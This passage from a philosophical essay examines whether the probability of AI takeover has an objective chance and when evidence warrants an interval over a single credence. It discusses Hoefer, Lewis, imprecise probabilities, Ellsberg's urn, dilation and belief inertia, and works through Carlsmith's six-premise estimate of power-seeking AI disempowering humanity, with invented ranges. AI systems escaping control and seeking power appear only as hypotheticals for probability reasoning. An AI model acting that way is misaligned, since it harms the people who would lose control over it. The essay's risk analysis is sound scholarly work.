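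The reason for matching credence to chance is also weaker for rare set-ups. Hoefer's version of the long-run defence is that chances, as he defines them, are usually close to actual frequencies, so a person who adopts them will do better in most series of guesses than someone who uses any other fixed number. He extends this to a single toss by arguing that a policy can't be reasonable for a series but unreasonable for each toss in it. But he concedes that the argument weakens when a set-up has few instances. Suppose that, in all of history, gamblers spin a 43-slot wheel 800 times and the ball lands on double zero 32 times. The frequency is 1/25 but the chance is still 1/43, and neither number is sure to do better in most short series of spins. If a set-up has only one instance, there are no series in which to compare them.

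On Hoefer's account, AI takeover probably has no defined objective chance, so the principal principle would give Ana no reason to keep or change her 10% credence.

### If the future is already determined

Even if takeover has an objective chance, that chance may have to be 0 or 1. Nobody knows whether our world is deterministic, meaning that its complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Standard quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for many events, but Bohmian mechanics is a deterministic version of it. If the world is deterministic, today's state and the laws already settle whether there will be a takeover. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* lists Popper, Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer among the philosophers who think that all chances would then be 0 or 1, and Loewer, Hoefer and Michael Strevens among those who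 disagree.

One argument for the first group's view uses the principal principle. Lewis treats information about history as admissible. Suppose we treat the laws the same way, and that history and the laws together entail a takeover. The probability axioms then require anyone who knows both to have a credence of 1 in takeover, and the principle requires that credence to equal the chance, so the chance must be 1. Hoefer replies that in a deterministic world history and the laws are jointly inadmissible, because they reveal the outcome directly, much as an eyewitness does. If so, the principle doesn't apply to someone who knows both, and the argument fails. Someone who knows only that a coin is fair can still match her credence in heads to a chance of 1/2.

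The two sides also explain the chance of heads differently. Lewis thought real coin tosses are chancy because air resistance depends partly on chance chemical events between the coin and the air. Hoefer instead relies on the deterministic model of a toss described by the mathematician Persi Diaconis. On a graph of the coin's upward speed and rate of spin, the combinations that produce heads and tails form alternating bands. Real tosses scatter across the bands without following their pattern, so about half land heads, which for Hoefer is enough to make the chance 1/2.

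Part of the dispute may be over what "chance" means. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* (2011) notes that some people use the word for any objective probability, but reserves it for the probabilities of quantum mechanics.

If Lewis's side is right and the world is deterministic, takeover has a chance of 0 or 1, and nobody knows which. Ana's credence of 10% then amounts to a 10% credence that the chance is 1, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The same reasoning applies to Ben's 0.1% and to any other credence, so the principal principle could not favour Ana's credence over Ben's, or Ben's over Ana's.

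### A chance with a date

In a world that is not deterministic, Lewis's chances change as history unfolds, as they did in his labyrinth. The seminar notes *Lewis on chance* (2006) give the rule: chances at a later time are the earlier chances conditionalised on everything that has happened in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2027 there is a 60% chance that companies will deploy a new type of AI system. If they deploy it, the chance of takeover is 15%, and if they don't, it is 1%. The chance of takeover in 2027 is therefore

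(0.6 × 0.15) + (0.4 × 0.01) = 0.094, or 9.4%.

If companies have deployed the system by 2030 and nothing else relevant has happened, the chance is then 15%. If they have decided never to deploy it, the chance is 1%.

A question about the chance of takeover therefore needs two dates, the deadline for the event and the time at which the chance holds. Unlike the asteroid's course, the chance of takeover could change. Someone who says 9.4% in 2027 and someone else who says 1% in 2030 may both be right. A warning can also lower the chance it describes. If governments forbid the new system because of the 9.4% figure, the later 1% doesn't show that the warning was mistaken, because the 9.4% already included a 40% chance that nobody would deploy the system, for this reason or any other. Someone deciding whether to deploy the system needs the 15% chance of takeover if it is deployed and the 1% chance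 if it isn't, and can ignore the 9.4%.

Hoefer rejects dated chances. On his view, a coin tossed at noon yesterday still has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads, even for people who saw it land tails. Their credence should differ from the chance only because they have inadmissible evidence. He thinks Lewis's dates specify an enormous set-up, the entire history of the world up to that moment. He could describe the example above with two smaller set-ups, one with deployment and one without, and wouldn't need a chance that companies choose either one. But each set-up would still need a stable pattern to support its chance of takeover.

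### When the chance is itself a range

The best-system account also has the problem that there may be no single best system. Nobody has an exact measure of simplicity, or an exact rate for trading it off against fit. Lewis hoped that nature would be "kind", so that one system would be best under any reasonable standard.

Claus Beisbart, a philosopher of physics, has argued that this hope fails for statistical mechanics. One could add to Albert and Loewer's system the claim that a certain particle had more than a certain amount of energy at the beginning of the universe. The new system would allow fewer initial states, so it could give a higher probability to what actually happened, but it would also be more complicated. One could keep adding details until only the exact initial state remained. The systems between these extremes form a continuous series in which none is clearly best, so Beisbart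 concludes that statistical mechanics provides no best-system chances.

Dardashti and colleagues accept that there may be no single best system but draw a different conclusion. They propose that an event's chance is the set of probabilities that the tied systems give it. The chance is a single number if the systems agree, as they may about whether a tritium atom will decay within 12.32 years, and imprecise if they disagree. Fenton-Glynn, a member of the group, developed the proposal further in *Unsharp Best System Chances* (2014). In *Imprecise Chance and the Best System Analysis*, he argues that defenders of Lewis's account should regard our world's high-level chances, meaning those outside fundamental physics, as imprecise. If takeover has a best-system chance, it is a high-level chance.

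In *Imprecise Chance and Chance-Credence Coordination*, Fenton-Glynn proposes a version of the principal principle under which someone who knows that a chance is imprecise should have an imprecise credence, represented by a set of probabilities. Dardashti and colleagues give a reason for imprecise credence. If the tied systems give an event probabilities between 1% and 30%, someone who knows this has no basis for preferring one system to another, and so no basis for choosing one number. A credence outside the range would be worse, because every tied system has to fit the actual frequencies fairly well, so bets at odds that none of them supports would do badly in the long run.

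Dardashti and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal. Betting according to the best-fitting of the tied systems would make the most money in the long run, so perhaps a person should follow that system and ignore the others. They admit this is a problem, but point out that it also arises when one system is clearly best, because favoring simplicity can make its chances differ from the actual frequencies. They also leave open whether the tied systems really disagree about large-scale events, which only detailed calculations could show. So the chance of takeover could be imprecise, but the argument doesn't establish how wide the range would be.

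An imprecise chance is different from a precise chance that nobody knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) credits the statistician Peter Walley with emphasising a similar distinction, between a correct but unknown probability and real indeterminacy. Ana could keep her precise 10% when she knew only that the chance was some number between 1% and 30%. If she knows instead that the chance itself is the whole range, Fenton-Glynn's principle requires her credence to be imprecise too.

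### Two hypotheses about takeover

Imprecision can also enter through the evidence about which chance hypothesis is true. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Ana considers only two. According to the first, the methods that keep today's AI systems under control will also work on much more capable ones, and the chance of takeover is 1%. According to the second, these methods will often fail, and the chance is 30%. If her credence in the second hypothesis is q, her credence in takeover should be

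(1 − q) × 0.01 + q × 0.30 = 0.01 + 0.29q.

If q is 0.3, the answer is 9.7%. But her evidence may be too thin to support a single value of q. If it only places q between 0.1 and 0.5, the answer ranges from 3.9% to 15.5%.

In this example each hypothesis gives a precise chance, and the range comes entirely from the evidence about which hypothesis is true. An imprecise chance would widen the range. If the second hypothesis gave takeover a chance of 20–40% instead of exactly 30%, the credence in takeover would range from 6.7% to 12.7% when q is 0.3, and from 2.9% to 20.5% when q is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5.

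How much these figures should influence Ben depends on which account of chance is correct. If takeover has a precise but unknown chance, as it could on the propensity and best-system accounts, anyone who is certain of the second hypothesis and has no inadmissible evidence must give takeover a credence of 30%. Ana and Ben could then disagree only about q or about which hypotheses to consider. In practice they would have trouble stating the hypotheses, because nobody knows how to derive a chance of takeover from a description of control methods. If takeover has an imprecise chance, Ana's credence would still be a range even if she knew exactly what that chance was.

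On Hoefer's account, the 1% and the 30% are probably Ana's own conditional credences rather than chances: how confident she is of takeover if the control methods work, and if they often fail. Her arithmetic still gives 9.7%, but Ben could agree that q is 0.3 and replace her 30% with 2%, which would lower the answer to 1.3%, and the principal principle would give Ana no grounds for objecting.

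## When does the evidence call for an interval instead of a number?

Even if takeover has no objective chance, Ana's credence in it should reflect her evidence. But her evidence seemed too thin to support a single value of q, her credence that today's control methods will often fail on more capable systems. She could pick a number anyway, such as 0.3, or she could have an imprecise credence, which philosophers represent with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence ever requires imprecise credences, and about whether a set is any less arbitrary than a number.

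### Belief as a set of probability functions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called such a set a representor. Each member is a complete, coherent probability function, like the one that described Ana's beliefs when they were precise. The lower probability of takeover is the greatest lower bound of its values across the members, and the upper probability is the least upper bound. If those values are all the numbers from 1% to 30%, the lower probability is 1% and the upper is 30%. The upper probability of takeover always equals 1 minus the lower probability of no takeover, so the lower probability of no takeover is 70% here.

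When Ana learns something, she conditionalises each member of her set separately. Suppose every member puts the probability of an escape before 2040 at 0.9 if takeover is coming and 0.3 if it is not. After an escape, the member that began at 1% moves to 2.9% and the member that began at 30% moves to 56%, so her interval becomes 2.9% to 56%. If 2040 arrives without an escape, her interval becomes roughly 0.1% to 5.8%. In other cases an interval can widen whichever way an observation turns out, a problem called dilation.

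In her survey chapter *Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani explains that whatever holds for every member of a person's representor holds for the person. Suppose Ana's interval is 0.5–15% for takeover before 2050 and 1–30% for takeover before 2100. The intervals overlap, but every member gives the later deadline at least as high a probability as the earlier one, so Ana is at least as confident of takeover by 2100. If some members rank takeover above a severe pandemic and others rank it below, there is no answer to which she considers more likely. She isn't more confident of either, and she doesn't consider them equally likely.

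### What an interval can mean

Someone who says "between 1% and 30%" may have a precise credence that she can't report exactly. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) gives readers five seconds to say how confident they are that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will produce 425 heads. Most would say something like "less than 1%", even if they know a formula that gives the exact answer. Isaac Levi called such reports "imprecise" and distinguished them from "indeterminate" credences, which have no exact value for the person to discover. Lyon compares the first case to weighing a marble on a poor scale, and the second to weighing a cloud, which even a perfect scale couldn't weigh exactly because a cloud has no exact edge. Many writers now use "imprecise" for both, although only an indeterminate credence needs a representor.

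The interval may also give the limits of an unknown chance rather than describe the speaker's credence. Her credence can then still be precise, as Walley's distinction implies.

Indeterminacy also differs from indifference. Suppose Ana can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if an AI system escapes before 2040 and a lottery ticket with a 36% chance of paying $100. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to either ticket will make her prefer that one. If her credence in an escape is indeterminate, she may still have no preference after the dollar is added.

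Dorr (2023), in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, says he doesn't understand what an imprecise credence is. Accounts of it differ so much that he doubts they all describe the same thing. One of his examples shows that lower and upper probabilities don't settle what a person's representor is. Suppose there are three possible futures: AI systems take over, people willingly hand them power, or people stay in charge. One representor contains every probability function over these futures. Another contains only those that give at least two of the futures the same probability. Both give each future, and each pair of futures, an interval from 0 to 1. It is hard to say what fact about a person would make one representor, rather than the other, the correct description of her. Dorr's complaint doesn't prove that imprecise credences are impossible, but anyone who tells Ana to have one should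 be able to explain how her comparisons or choices would change.

### The evidential argument

The main argument for intervals, which James Joyce and Scott Sturgeon have developed, starts from the claim that evidence varies in balance, weight and specificity. Balance is how far the evidence favours a proposition over its negation. Weight is how much evidence there is. John Maynard Keynes observed in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds weight. (He wrote of the "weight of argument", and Peden (2018) keeps that phrase because lawyers typically use "weight of evidence" to mean balance.) Specificity is how narrowly the evidence picks out a probability. "This coin's chance of heads is 2/3" is more specific than "this coin's chance of heads is between 2/3 and 1".

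The next premise is that a single number shows only the balance of the evidence. Suppose you know that one coin is fair, and have seen it land heads in about half of 100 tosses. A second coin comes from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias, and you have never seen it tossed. If you must give a probability of heads for each, 50% is the natural answer both times, although you know far more about the first coin.

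The last premise is that a belief should match the character of the evidence behind it. In Sturgeon's words, "evidential precision begets attitudinal precision", and imprecise evidence likewise leads to an imprecise attitude. Your credence in heads should then be exactly 50% for the fair coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the other coin.

Joyce adds that someone who answers 50% is claiming more than it seems. If she spreads her credence evenly over the second coin's possible biases, she must treat every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, as equally probable. Each number then has a probability of 1/101, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. That is 1/606 more than the 1/6 probability that a fair die will land on one, so she should slightly prefer betting on fewer than 17 heads to betting on the die. Joyce doubts that ignorance about a coin can justify such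 a precise judgement.

Supporters of the argument disagree about how much evidence is imprecise. According to Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, many count any evidence as imprecise if it doesn't establish a precise chance. Others count only evidence that is very incomplete or that conflicts, as when both sides in a trial present a strong case. Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* gives an example of incomplete evidence. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Elga defends precise credences, but he quotes Levi's view that a definite number can sometimes be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The evidence about takeover would count as imprecise by either standard, since nobody knows the chance of takeover and informed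 people disagree about what the evidence shows.

The matching premise is the least secure. Lyon finds it plausible and assumes it, but he knows of no argument for or against it. It also leaves open which feature of the evidence the width of an interval should match. Weight, the obvious candidate, gives the wrong result in some cases. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in unknown proportion, so your credence in drawing blue is 0–70%. A friend you usually trust says that 30 to 60 of the balls are blue, and your interval narrows to 30–60%. Then a friend you trust even more convinces you that the first was lying, and it widens to about 0–70% again. You now have more evidence than at the start, but your interval is no narrower. Lyon therefore treats the width as a measure of specificity, not weight.

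### Ellsberg's urn

People's choices between bets provide a different kind of support for intervals. In an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Somebody draws one marble, and four bets are available:

| Bet | Pays if red | Pays if blue | Pays if yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $1 | $0 | $0 |
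| Blue | $0 | $1 | $0 |
| Not blue | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Not red | $0 | $1 | $1 |

Many people prefer "Red" to "Blue" and "Not red" to "Not blue". In each pair they choose the bet whose probability they know. But no precise probabilities can justify both choices for someone who maximises expected winnings. Let r, b and y be her probabilities for the three colours. The first preference requires r > b, but the second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r.

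A representor can accommodate both choices. Every member assigns red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 across members, and yellow gets the rest. If a cautious person judges each bet by the lowest expected payoff that any member assigns it, "Red" gets 1/3 and "Blue" gets 0, while "Not red" gets 2/3 and "Not blue" gets 1/3. She therefore makes the popular choice both times, although this decision rule has its own problems. The example also shows how indeterminate credences differ from precise ones that a person can't report. If she had precise credences, even ones she couldn't report, a single probability function would fit both her choices, and no such function does.

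The pattern appears in many experiments, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some that suggest it is rarer than people usually assume. But the pattern doesn't prove that people have indeterminate credences. In everyday life, a stranger who offers you a bet often knows something you don't. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that this makes people suspicious of bets on the urn too, and that a person with precise probabilities who suspected a trick could make the same choices.

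### What a precise credence can express

Defenders of precise credences can reply that a person's probabilities show the weight of her evidence as well as its balance. A single number may show only the balance, but her full probability function also contains her conditional probabilities, which show how she would respond to new information. Brian Skyrms calls a credence resilient if new information would change it little. Take someone who spreads her credence evenly over the possible biases of the untested coin. If it lands heads once, her credence in heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 67%. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, another head would raise it only from 50% to 50.5%. Her credence is more resilient because she has more evidence. In the same way, we could learn how much evidence Ana has by asking whether a single escape would raise her 10% to, say, 25% or barely change it.

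The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that resilience can't justify a preference for betting on the fair coin, because someone who maximises expected winnings considers only her current probabilities, which are the same for both coins. This is a problem for the precise view only if the preference is rational. Someone who sees no reason to pay extra for a bet on the fair coin can accept that resilience fully explains the difference between the coins.

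Carr suggests instead that if imprecise evidence exists, it calls for uncertainty about what the evidence supports, and that this uncertainty is compatible with a precise credence. Ana might have a credence of 10% in takeover but doubt whether 10% is the right response to her evidence. This gives Carr a reply to Joyce's calculation. A person with an even spread will prefer a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet on the die, but she needn't be sure that choosing the die would be a mistake, because she may doubt that her evidence supports an even spread.

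Carr doesn't explain how Ana should arrive at 10%, and she thinks it would undermine her view to try. If the evidence is imprecise, a rational person withholds judgement about which credences are rational. One principle, from David Christensen, would make Ana's credence the average of those that might be rational, weighted by how confident she is in each. If she gave 50% to the hypothesis that her evidence supports a credence of 2%, 30% to 10% and 20% to 25%, her own credence should be

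(0.5 × 2%) + (0.3 × 10%) + (0.2 × 25%) = 9%.

But she may be just as unsure about the weights, and Ben could choose different ones.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is a useful test of these views because he gave a probability for each step in his argument. Each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises, so he could multiply them. The ranges in the table's last column are invented for illustration.

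| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 50–80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70–90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20–60% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 40–80% |
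| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 20–60% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90–100% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 0.5–21%** |

The top of the final range is about 41 times the bottom, although no single premise's probability varies by more than a factor of three. The third and fifth premises together account for a factor of nine. If the third varied and the rest stayed at Carlsmith's values, the result would range from 2.6% to 7.7%.

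The endpoints of 0.5% and 21% are also right only if the representor contains one member with the lowest value for all six premises and another with the highest. Ana might have reason to leave such members out. Suppose she thinks governments will be more alarmed and better prepared if safe systems prove hard to build, so that in every member the probabilities of the third and fifth premises add up to 80%. The result then ranges only from 1.5% to 9.2%, although each premise has the same range as before. A representor can include this connection between the premises, which a list of six intervals would leave out.

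The connection matters just as much on the precise view. If Ana treated the six premises separately and spread her credence evenly over each range, her average would be 4.7%. If she gave half her credence to all the lowest values being right and half to all the highest being right, it would be 10.6%. Carlsmith worries that people who estimate premises one at a time may treat them as less correlated than they are.

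When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for his premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. The first range shows how sensitive the product is to its inputs. The second suggests that he had trouble reporting his credence, or had no stable credence to report. Neither shows that his evidence required an indeterminate credence. His revised estimate of more than 10% is compatible with the illustrative interval of 0.5–21%, but a fall to 1% would have been too, so the revision only weakly supports the interval.

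### What could justify the endpoints?

If 5% is too exact, Ben may ask why 21% is any better. In Ellsberg's urn, the endpoints come from counting marbles. Roger White has stated, but not endorsed, a more general rule that a person's interval should cover every chance her evidence leaves open. According to Mahtani, Joyce prefers a weaker version that applies only when the person has no relevant evidence beyond the range of possible chances. Suppose you know that a coin's chance of heads is between 20% and 80%, and that it came from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads had a counterpart equally biased towards tails. White's rule requires the whole interval, while Joyce's allows you to choose 50%.

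Neither rule gives Ana useful endpoints for takeover. If takeover has an objective chance, she can't measure it or place firm limits on it, so a rule that covered every open possibility would leave her with an interval close to 0–100%.

The endpoints of an interval sometimes follow logically from other credences. Suppose Ana has a credence of 60% that a company will deploy a dangerous system and 50% that governments will be unable to contain one, but no evidence about how the two are related. The probability that both are true is at least 60% + 50% − 100% = 10%, and at most 50%. If she multiplied her credences to get 30%, she would be assuming without evidence that the two are independent. The interval from 10% to 50% is therefore better supported than any number inside it, although she still has to justify the 60% and the 50%.

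Carr argues that intervals are generally no less arbitrary than numbers. Suppose someone's credence that the next object from Elga's bag will be toothpaste is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. What evidence could favour that interval over one from 0.2 to 0.80001? A defender of intervals might say that both are permissible, but then a defender of precise credences can say the same about 0.44 and 0.45. The defender of intervals might instead insist on the full interval from 0 to 1 whenever the chance is unknown. But people hardly ever know a chance exactly, so they would then have the same credence in nearly everything, including AI takeover.

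The most natural reply is that the interval's boundaries are vague. Christensen compares an interval to saying which two latitudes Lake Champlain lies between. The lake has no exact northernmost point, but the two latitudes still describe its position much better than one latitude in the middle would. Patrick Maher objects that some probabilities, such as that of intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy, have much less definite boundaries than a lake. The probability of AI takeover is likely closer to the Andromeda case than to the lake.

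One way to represent vague boundaries is to let probability functions belong to a representor to different degrees, so that values near the edges count for less. Carr thinks this gives up the case for sets, because once every probability has a weight, the set has no further use and the weights look just like a person's credences about what her evidence supports. Lyon, who proposes such a model, denies that the degrees of membership are higher-order probabilities. But then he needs another account of what they measure, and Dorr's complaint applies to them too.

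Walley usually treated an interval as an incomplete description of a belief. He accepted that if it were a complete description, its endpoints would require judgements as exact as a precise probability does. On his usual reading, Ana's "1–30%" means that she is at least 1% and at most 30% confident of takeover, and leaves open whether she could be more precise. She can defend each limit separately and widen the interval if she is in doubt. This makes the endpoints much easier to justify, but the interval no longer shows that her belief is indeterminate.

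### When to use an interval

These arguments suggest that an interval is appropriate when a person has reasons to exclude the values outside it but no reason to prefer one value inside it to another, and when further calculation or reflection on the same evidence would not give her such a reason. The probability of drawing blue from Ellsberg's urn meets these conditions, at least if the symmetry between blue and yellow is not a reason to prefer 1/3. The probability of 425 heads in 1,000 tosses does not, because a calculation would produce the number. The asteroid case does not either, because the astronomers could use their model of measurement error to weight the possible trajectories.

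An interval of 20–60% for Carlsmith's third premise passes part of the test. Ana may well have no reason to prefer 35% to 45%, so a single number would overstate what she knows. Excluding the values outside the interval is harder. Ben could accept Carlsmith's figures for the other four premises but give the third and fifth only 5% each. The product would be about 0.08%, close to the 0.1% he gives to takeover before 2100 and well below the bottom of the illustrative range. To exclude his answer, Ana would need evidence that at least one of those two premises is more probable than he thinks.

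## Do imprecise credences respond sensibly to new evidence?

Evidence can settle Ana's disagreement with Ben only if her credence responds to it properly. Critics say that imprecise credences often don't. An interval can widen whichever way an observation turns out, which philosophers call dilation. In other cases no amount of evidence narrows the interval, which they call belief inertia.

### The painted coin

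Roger White described a puzzling case of dilation in 2010. To apply it to takeover, suppose the members of Ana's representor between them assign every probability from 1% to 40% to takeover before 2100, and an oracle knows whether it will happen. The oracle paints over a fair coin so that Ana can't tell heads from tails, then writes "takeover" on one side and "no takeover" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. Ana knows this rule. The oracle tosses the coin, and it lands with "takeover" facing up.

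If "takeover" is true, Ana is looking at heads, and if it is false she is looking at tails. So she has learned that the coin landed heads if and only if takeover is coming. Take a member of her representor that gives takeover a probability of x and treats the toss as independent of it. Before the toss, the possibilities are these:

| Result | Side facing up | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, takeover | "Takeover" | x/2 |
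| Heads, no takeover | "No takeover" | (1 − x)/2 |
| Tails, takeover | "No takeover" | x/2 |
| Tails, no takeover | "Takeover" | (1 − x)/2 |

Once Ana sees "takeover", only the top and bottom rows are still possible, and their probabilities add up to 1/2. The probabilities of heads and of takeover are now both x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x. Ana's credence in takeover is still 1–40%, but her credence in heads has gone from exactly 50% to 1–40%. If "no takeover" had landed facing up, her credence in heads would have become 60–99%, so either result makes her credence in heads imprecise, even though she knew the coin was fair.

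### Chance and expected future credence

This is consistent with the principal principle, under which Ana should keep her credence in heads at the known chance of 50% unless she has inadmissible evidence. The side facing up is inadmissible evidence because it reveals something about the result of the toss that nobody could have learned from the coin's history. It also matters if Ana's credences are precise. If she gave takeover exactly 10%, seeing "takeover" should lower her credence in heads to 10%, because the statement would probably be false and the coin would therefore probably have landed tails. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the observation is irrelevant to heads only for someone who gives the statement a probability of exactly 50%.

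White also appeals to the Reflection Principle, which van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It requires your current credence in a proposition, conditional on your later credence in it being r, to be r. Your current credence should therefore equal your expected future credence. The principle has exceptions for people who expect to forget things or to think badly, but Ana expects only to learn something. If she gave takeover exactly 10%, she would expect her credence in heads to become 10% or 90% with equal probability. The average is 50%, which matches her current credence, as Reflection requires.

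The conflict arises in White's original version, where you have no idea whether the statement is true and your credence in it is the whole interval from 0 to 1. After the toss, your credence in heads will also be 0 to 1, whichever side lands facing up. You know this before the toss, so Reflection seems to require that credence now, while the principal principle requires 50%. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, describe the puzzle as a clash between these two principles. White solves it by using the principle of indifference to give the statement a credence of exactly 50%.

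Topey claims in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that any imprecision about the statement leads to the same inconsistency. But the argument needs an interval that is symmetrical around 50%, such as 30–70%, so that both observations lead to the same interval for heads. Ana's 1–40% would lead to two different intervals. She knows that her credence in heads will become imprecise, but that alone isn't a violation. Someone about to open an envelope knows she will soon be certain of its contents, but she needn't be certain now.

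### What the interval leaves out

Joyce accepts dilation but denies that it violates Reflection, even in White's version. If "takeover" lands facing up, every member of the representor assigns heads the same probability as takeover, and if "no takeover" does, the same probability as no takeover. A member that began with 80% for takeover therefore moves to 80% for heads in the first case and 20% in the second. The interval for heads is 0 to 1 in both cases, but the sets of probability functions differ, so you don't know in advance which state of belief you will be in. Each member also satisfies Reflection separately, since its two possible new probabilities for heads average to 50%, the probability it started with.

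Topey replies that a difference elsewhere in a person's beliefs shouldn't matter. Mark can't remember who came to his party, and his credence that Amanda was there is 30%. A friend will tell him either that Amanda was there if and only if Becky was, or that Amanda was there if and only if Carl was. By stipulation, either message will raise his credence about Amanda to 50%. The messages would give him different beliefs about whose attendance matched Amanda's, but he should still move to 50% now, before he hears the message.

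Joyce can answer that Mark's two future credences about Amanda are the same number, whereas the two possible future credences in the coin game share only an interval, which summarises a credence without fully describing it. Topey argues that this answer has an absurd consequence. If your two possible future credences in heads really differ, your present credences in the statement and its negation must differ too, because your credence in heads will match one or the other depending on how the coin lands, and the toss changes neither. They would differ even though you have no evidence for either the statement or its negation. This is a serious difficulty for someone who is completely ignorant, but Ana isn't, since she already has different credences in takeover (1–40%) and no takeover (60–99%).

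Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum offer another defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises. The coin game involves learning that one proposition is true if and only if another is, and such evidence has surprising effects on precise credences too. Suppose Ana gives 10% to takeover and 10% to an unrelated lottery ticket winning, then learns that either both will happen or neither will. Her credence in both was 1% and her credence in neither was 81%, so her credence in takeover falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. Many people would expect it to stay at 10%. Our intuitions about such cases are therefore weak evidence against imprecise credences, although it isn't clear that every case of dilation has this form.

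Eva and Stern show that a similar loss of opinion can happen to someone who has no numerical credences and only judges some propositions at least as likely as others. Suppose she considers heads and tails equally likely on a fair coin, and has no view about whether a second coin is more likely to land black or grey. She then learns that the first coin landed heads if and only if the second landed black. Heads and black are now either both true or both false, so if she still has no view about black and grey, she can't have one about heads and tails. Avoiding this therefore requires giving up some basic rule for comparing propositions, not just sets of probabilities.

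*A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle* (Lingamneni 2014) defends suspending judgement after the toss by considering many rounds of the game, each with a different unknown statement. Half of all tosses land heads, but among those that land with the statement facing up rather than its negation, the share of heads equals the share of true statements, which the player doesn't know. If she keeps offering bets on heads at 50 cents after each toss, a bettor who can answer 70% of questions about French history will win money from her whenever the statements are about French history. Suspending judgement protects her from this, but it would also make her refuse good bets, such as a $1 bet on heads offered to her for 33 cents in every round. Lingamneni answers that she should accept such bets, because an opponent who makes the offer every time can't select the rounds that favour him. A takeover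 could happen only once, so a defence that relies on many rounds is of little help to Ana.

Dilation also makes it harder to say why evidence is worth having. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly, a person with precise credences can expect free information to improve her choices. Suppose Ana's credence in takeover is 1–99%, and she judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff, like the cautious person at Ellsberg's urn. Before the toss, a $1 bet on heads is worth 50 cents to her. After she sees how the coin lands, whichever side is up, the bet is worth 1 cent. If she has to decide whether to buy it for 40 cents, she might prefer not to look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, later work recovers only part of Good's result for imprecise credences.

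### Why a wide interval can stay wide

Belief inertia is a different problem. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, explains it with a coin of unknown bias. Before any tosses, a person has a prior, a distribution of her credence over the coin's possible chances of heads. In a convenient family of priors, the beta distributions, two positive numbers α and β work like imaginary heads and tails that she has already seen. Her credence that the next toss will land heads is

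α / (α + β).

After n real tosses, y of which land heads, it becomes

(α + y) / (α + β + n).

If her evidence doesn't rule out any prior, her representor contains all of these, and her credence in heads is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Now suppose that the coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Three of the priors respond as follows:

| α | β | Credence in heads before | Credence in heads after |
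|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 8,500 | 500 | 94.4% | 90% |
| 500 | 98,500 | 0.5% | 1% |

The same is possible for any value between 0 and 1. A prior with α + β = S ends at x if α = x(S + n) − y, which is possible when S is large enough. So the interval is still 0 to 1 after 1,000 tosses, and would be after a million. Each prior would eventually lead to the right answer if the tosses continued, but at every stage the representor contains others so strong that the data have hardly moved them.

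A single hypothesis can produce the same result. If Ana's credence in takeover were 0 to 1, and every member of her set treated an escape as three times as probable if takeover is coming as if it isn't, an escape would raise every value between the endpoints. A member that began at 75% would move to 90%, and one that began at about 0.34% would move to 1%. Her interval would still be 0 to 1, because the raised values would still fill it.

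Joyce accepts this result. He argues that someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also knows nothing about how tosses should change her opinion, so she "cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". Walley thought it unsurprising that complete ignorance leads to no useful conclusions, and pointed out that credences close to complete ignorance can still lead to reasonable ones. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that nobody should use the interval from 0 to 1 to represent a person's belief.

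Vallinder argues that the problem affects far more than unusual coins. Suppose a person's representor must contain every probability function compatible with her evidence, as Joyce's argument for imprecision suggests. Before she has any evidence, almost every function is compatible with it. The principal principle excludes some, but it only restricts her credences conditional on a known chance, and she doesn't start out knowing any chances. So her credence starts at 0 to 1 for every proposition that could be either true or false. Deferring to an expert doesn't help, because her credence that the person is an expert is also 0 to 1. She therefore stays at 0 to 1 for each proposition unless her evidence logically entails it or its negation. Nothing anyone has observed about AI entails that a takeover will or won't happen before 2100, so on this view Ana could never have reached 1–40%.

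Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia could make a person's beliefs depend on whether she thought of a possibility before or after she received the relevant evidence. Two people could then know the same facts about AI incidents and still have different beliefs, because one thought of a particular kind of failure before learning those facts and the other afterwards.

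### Remedies and their costs

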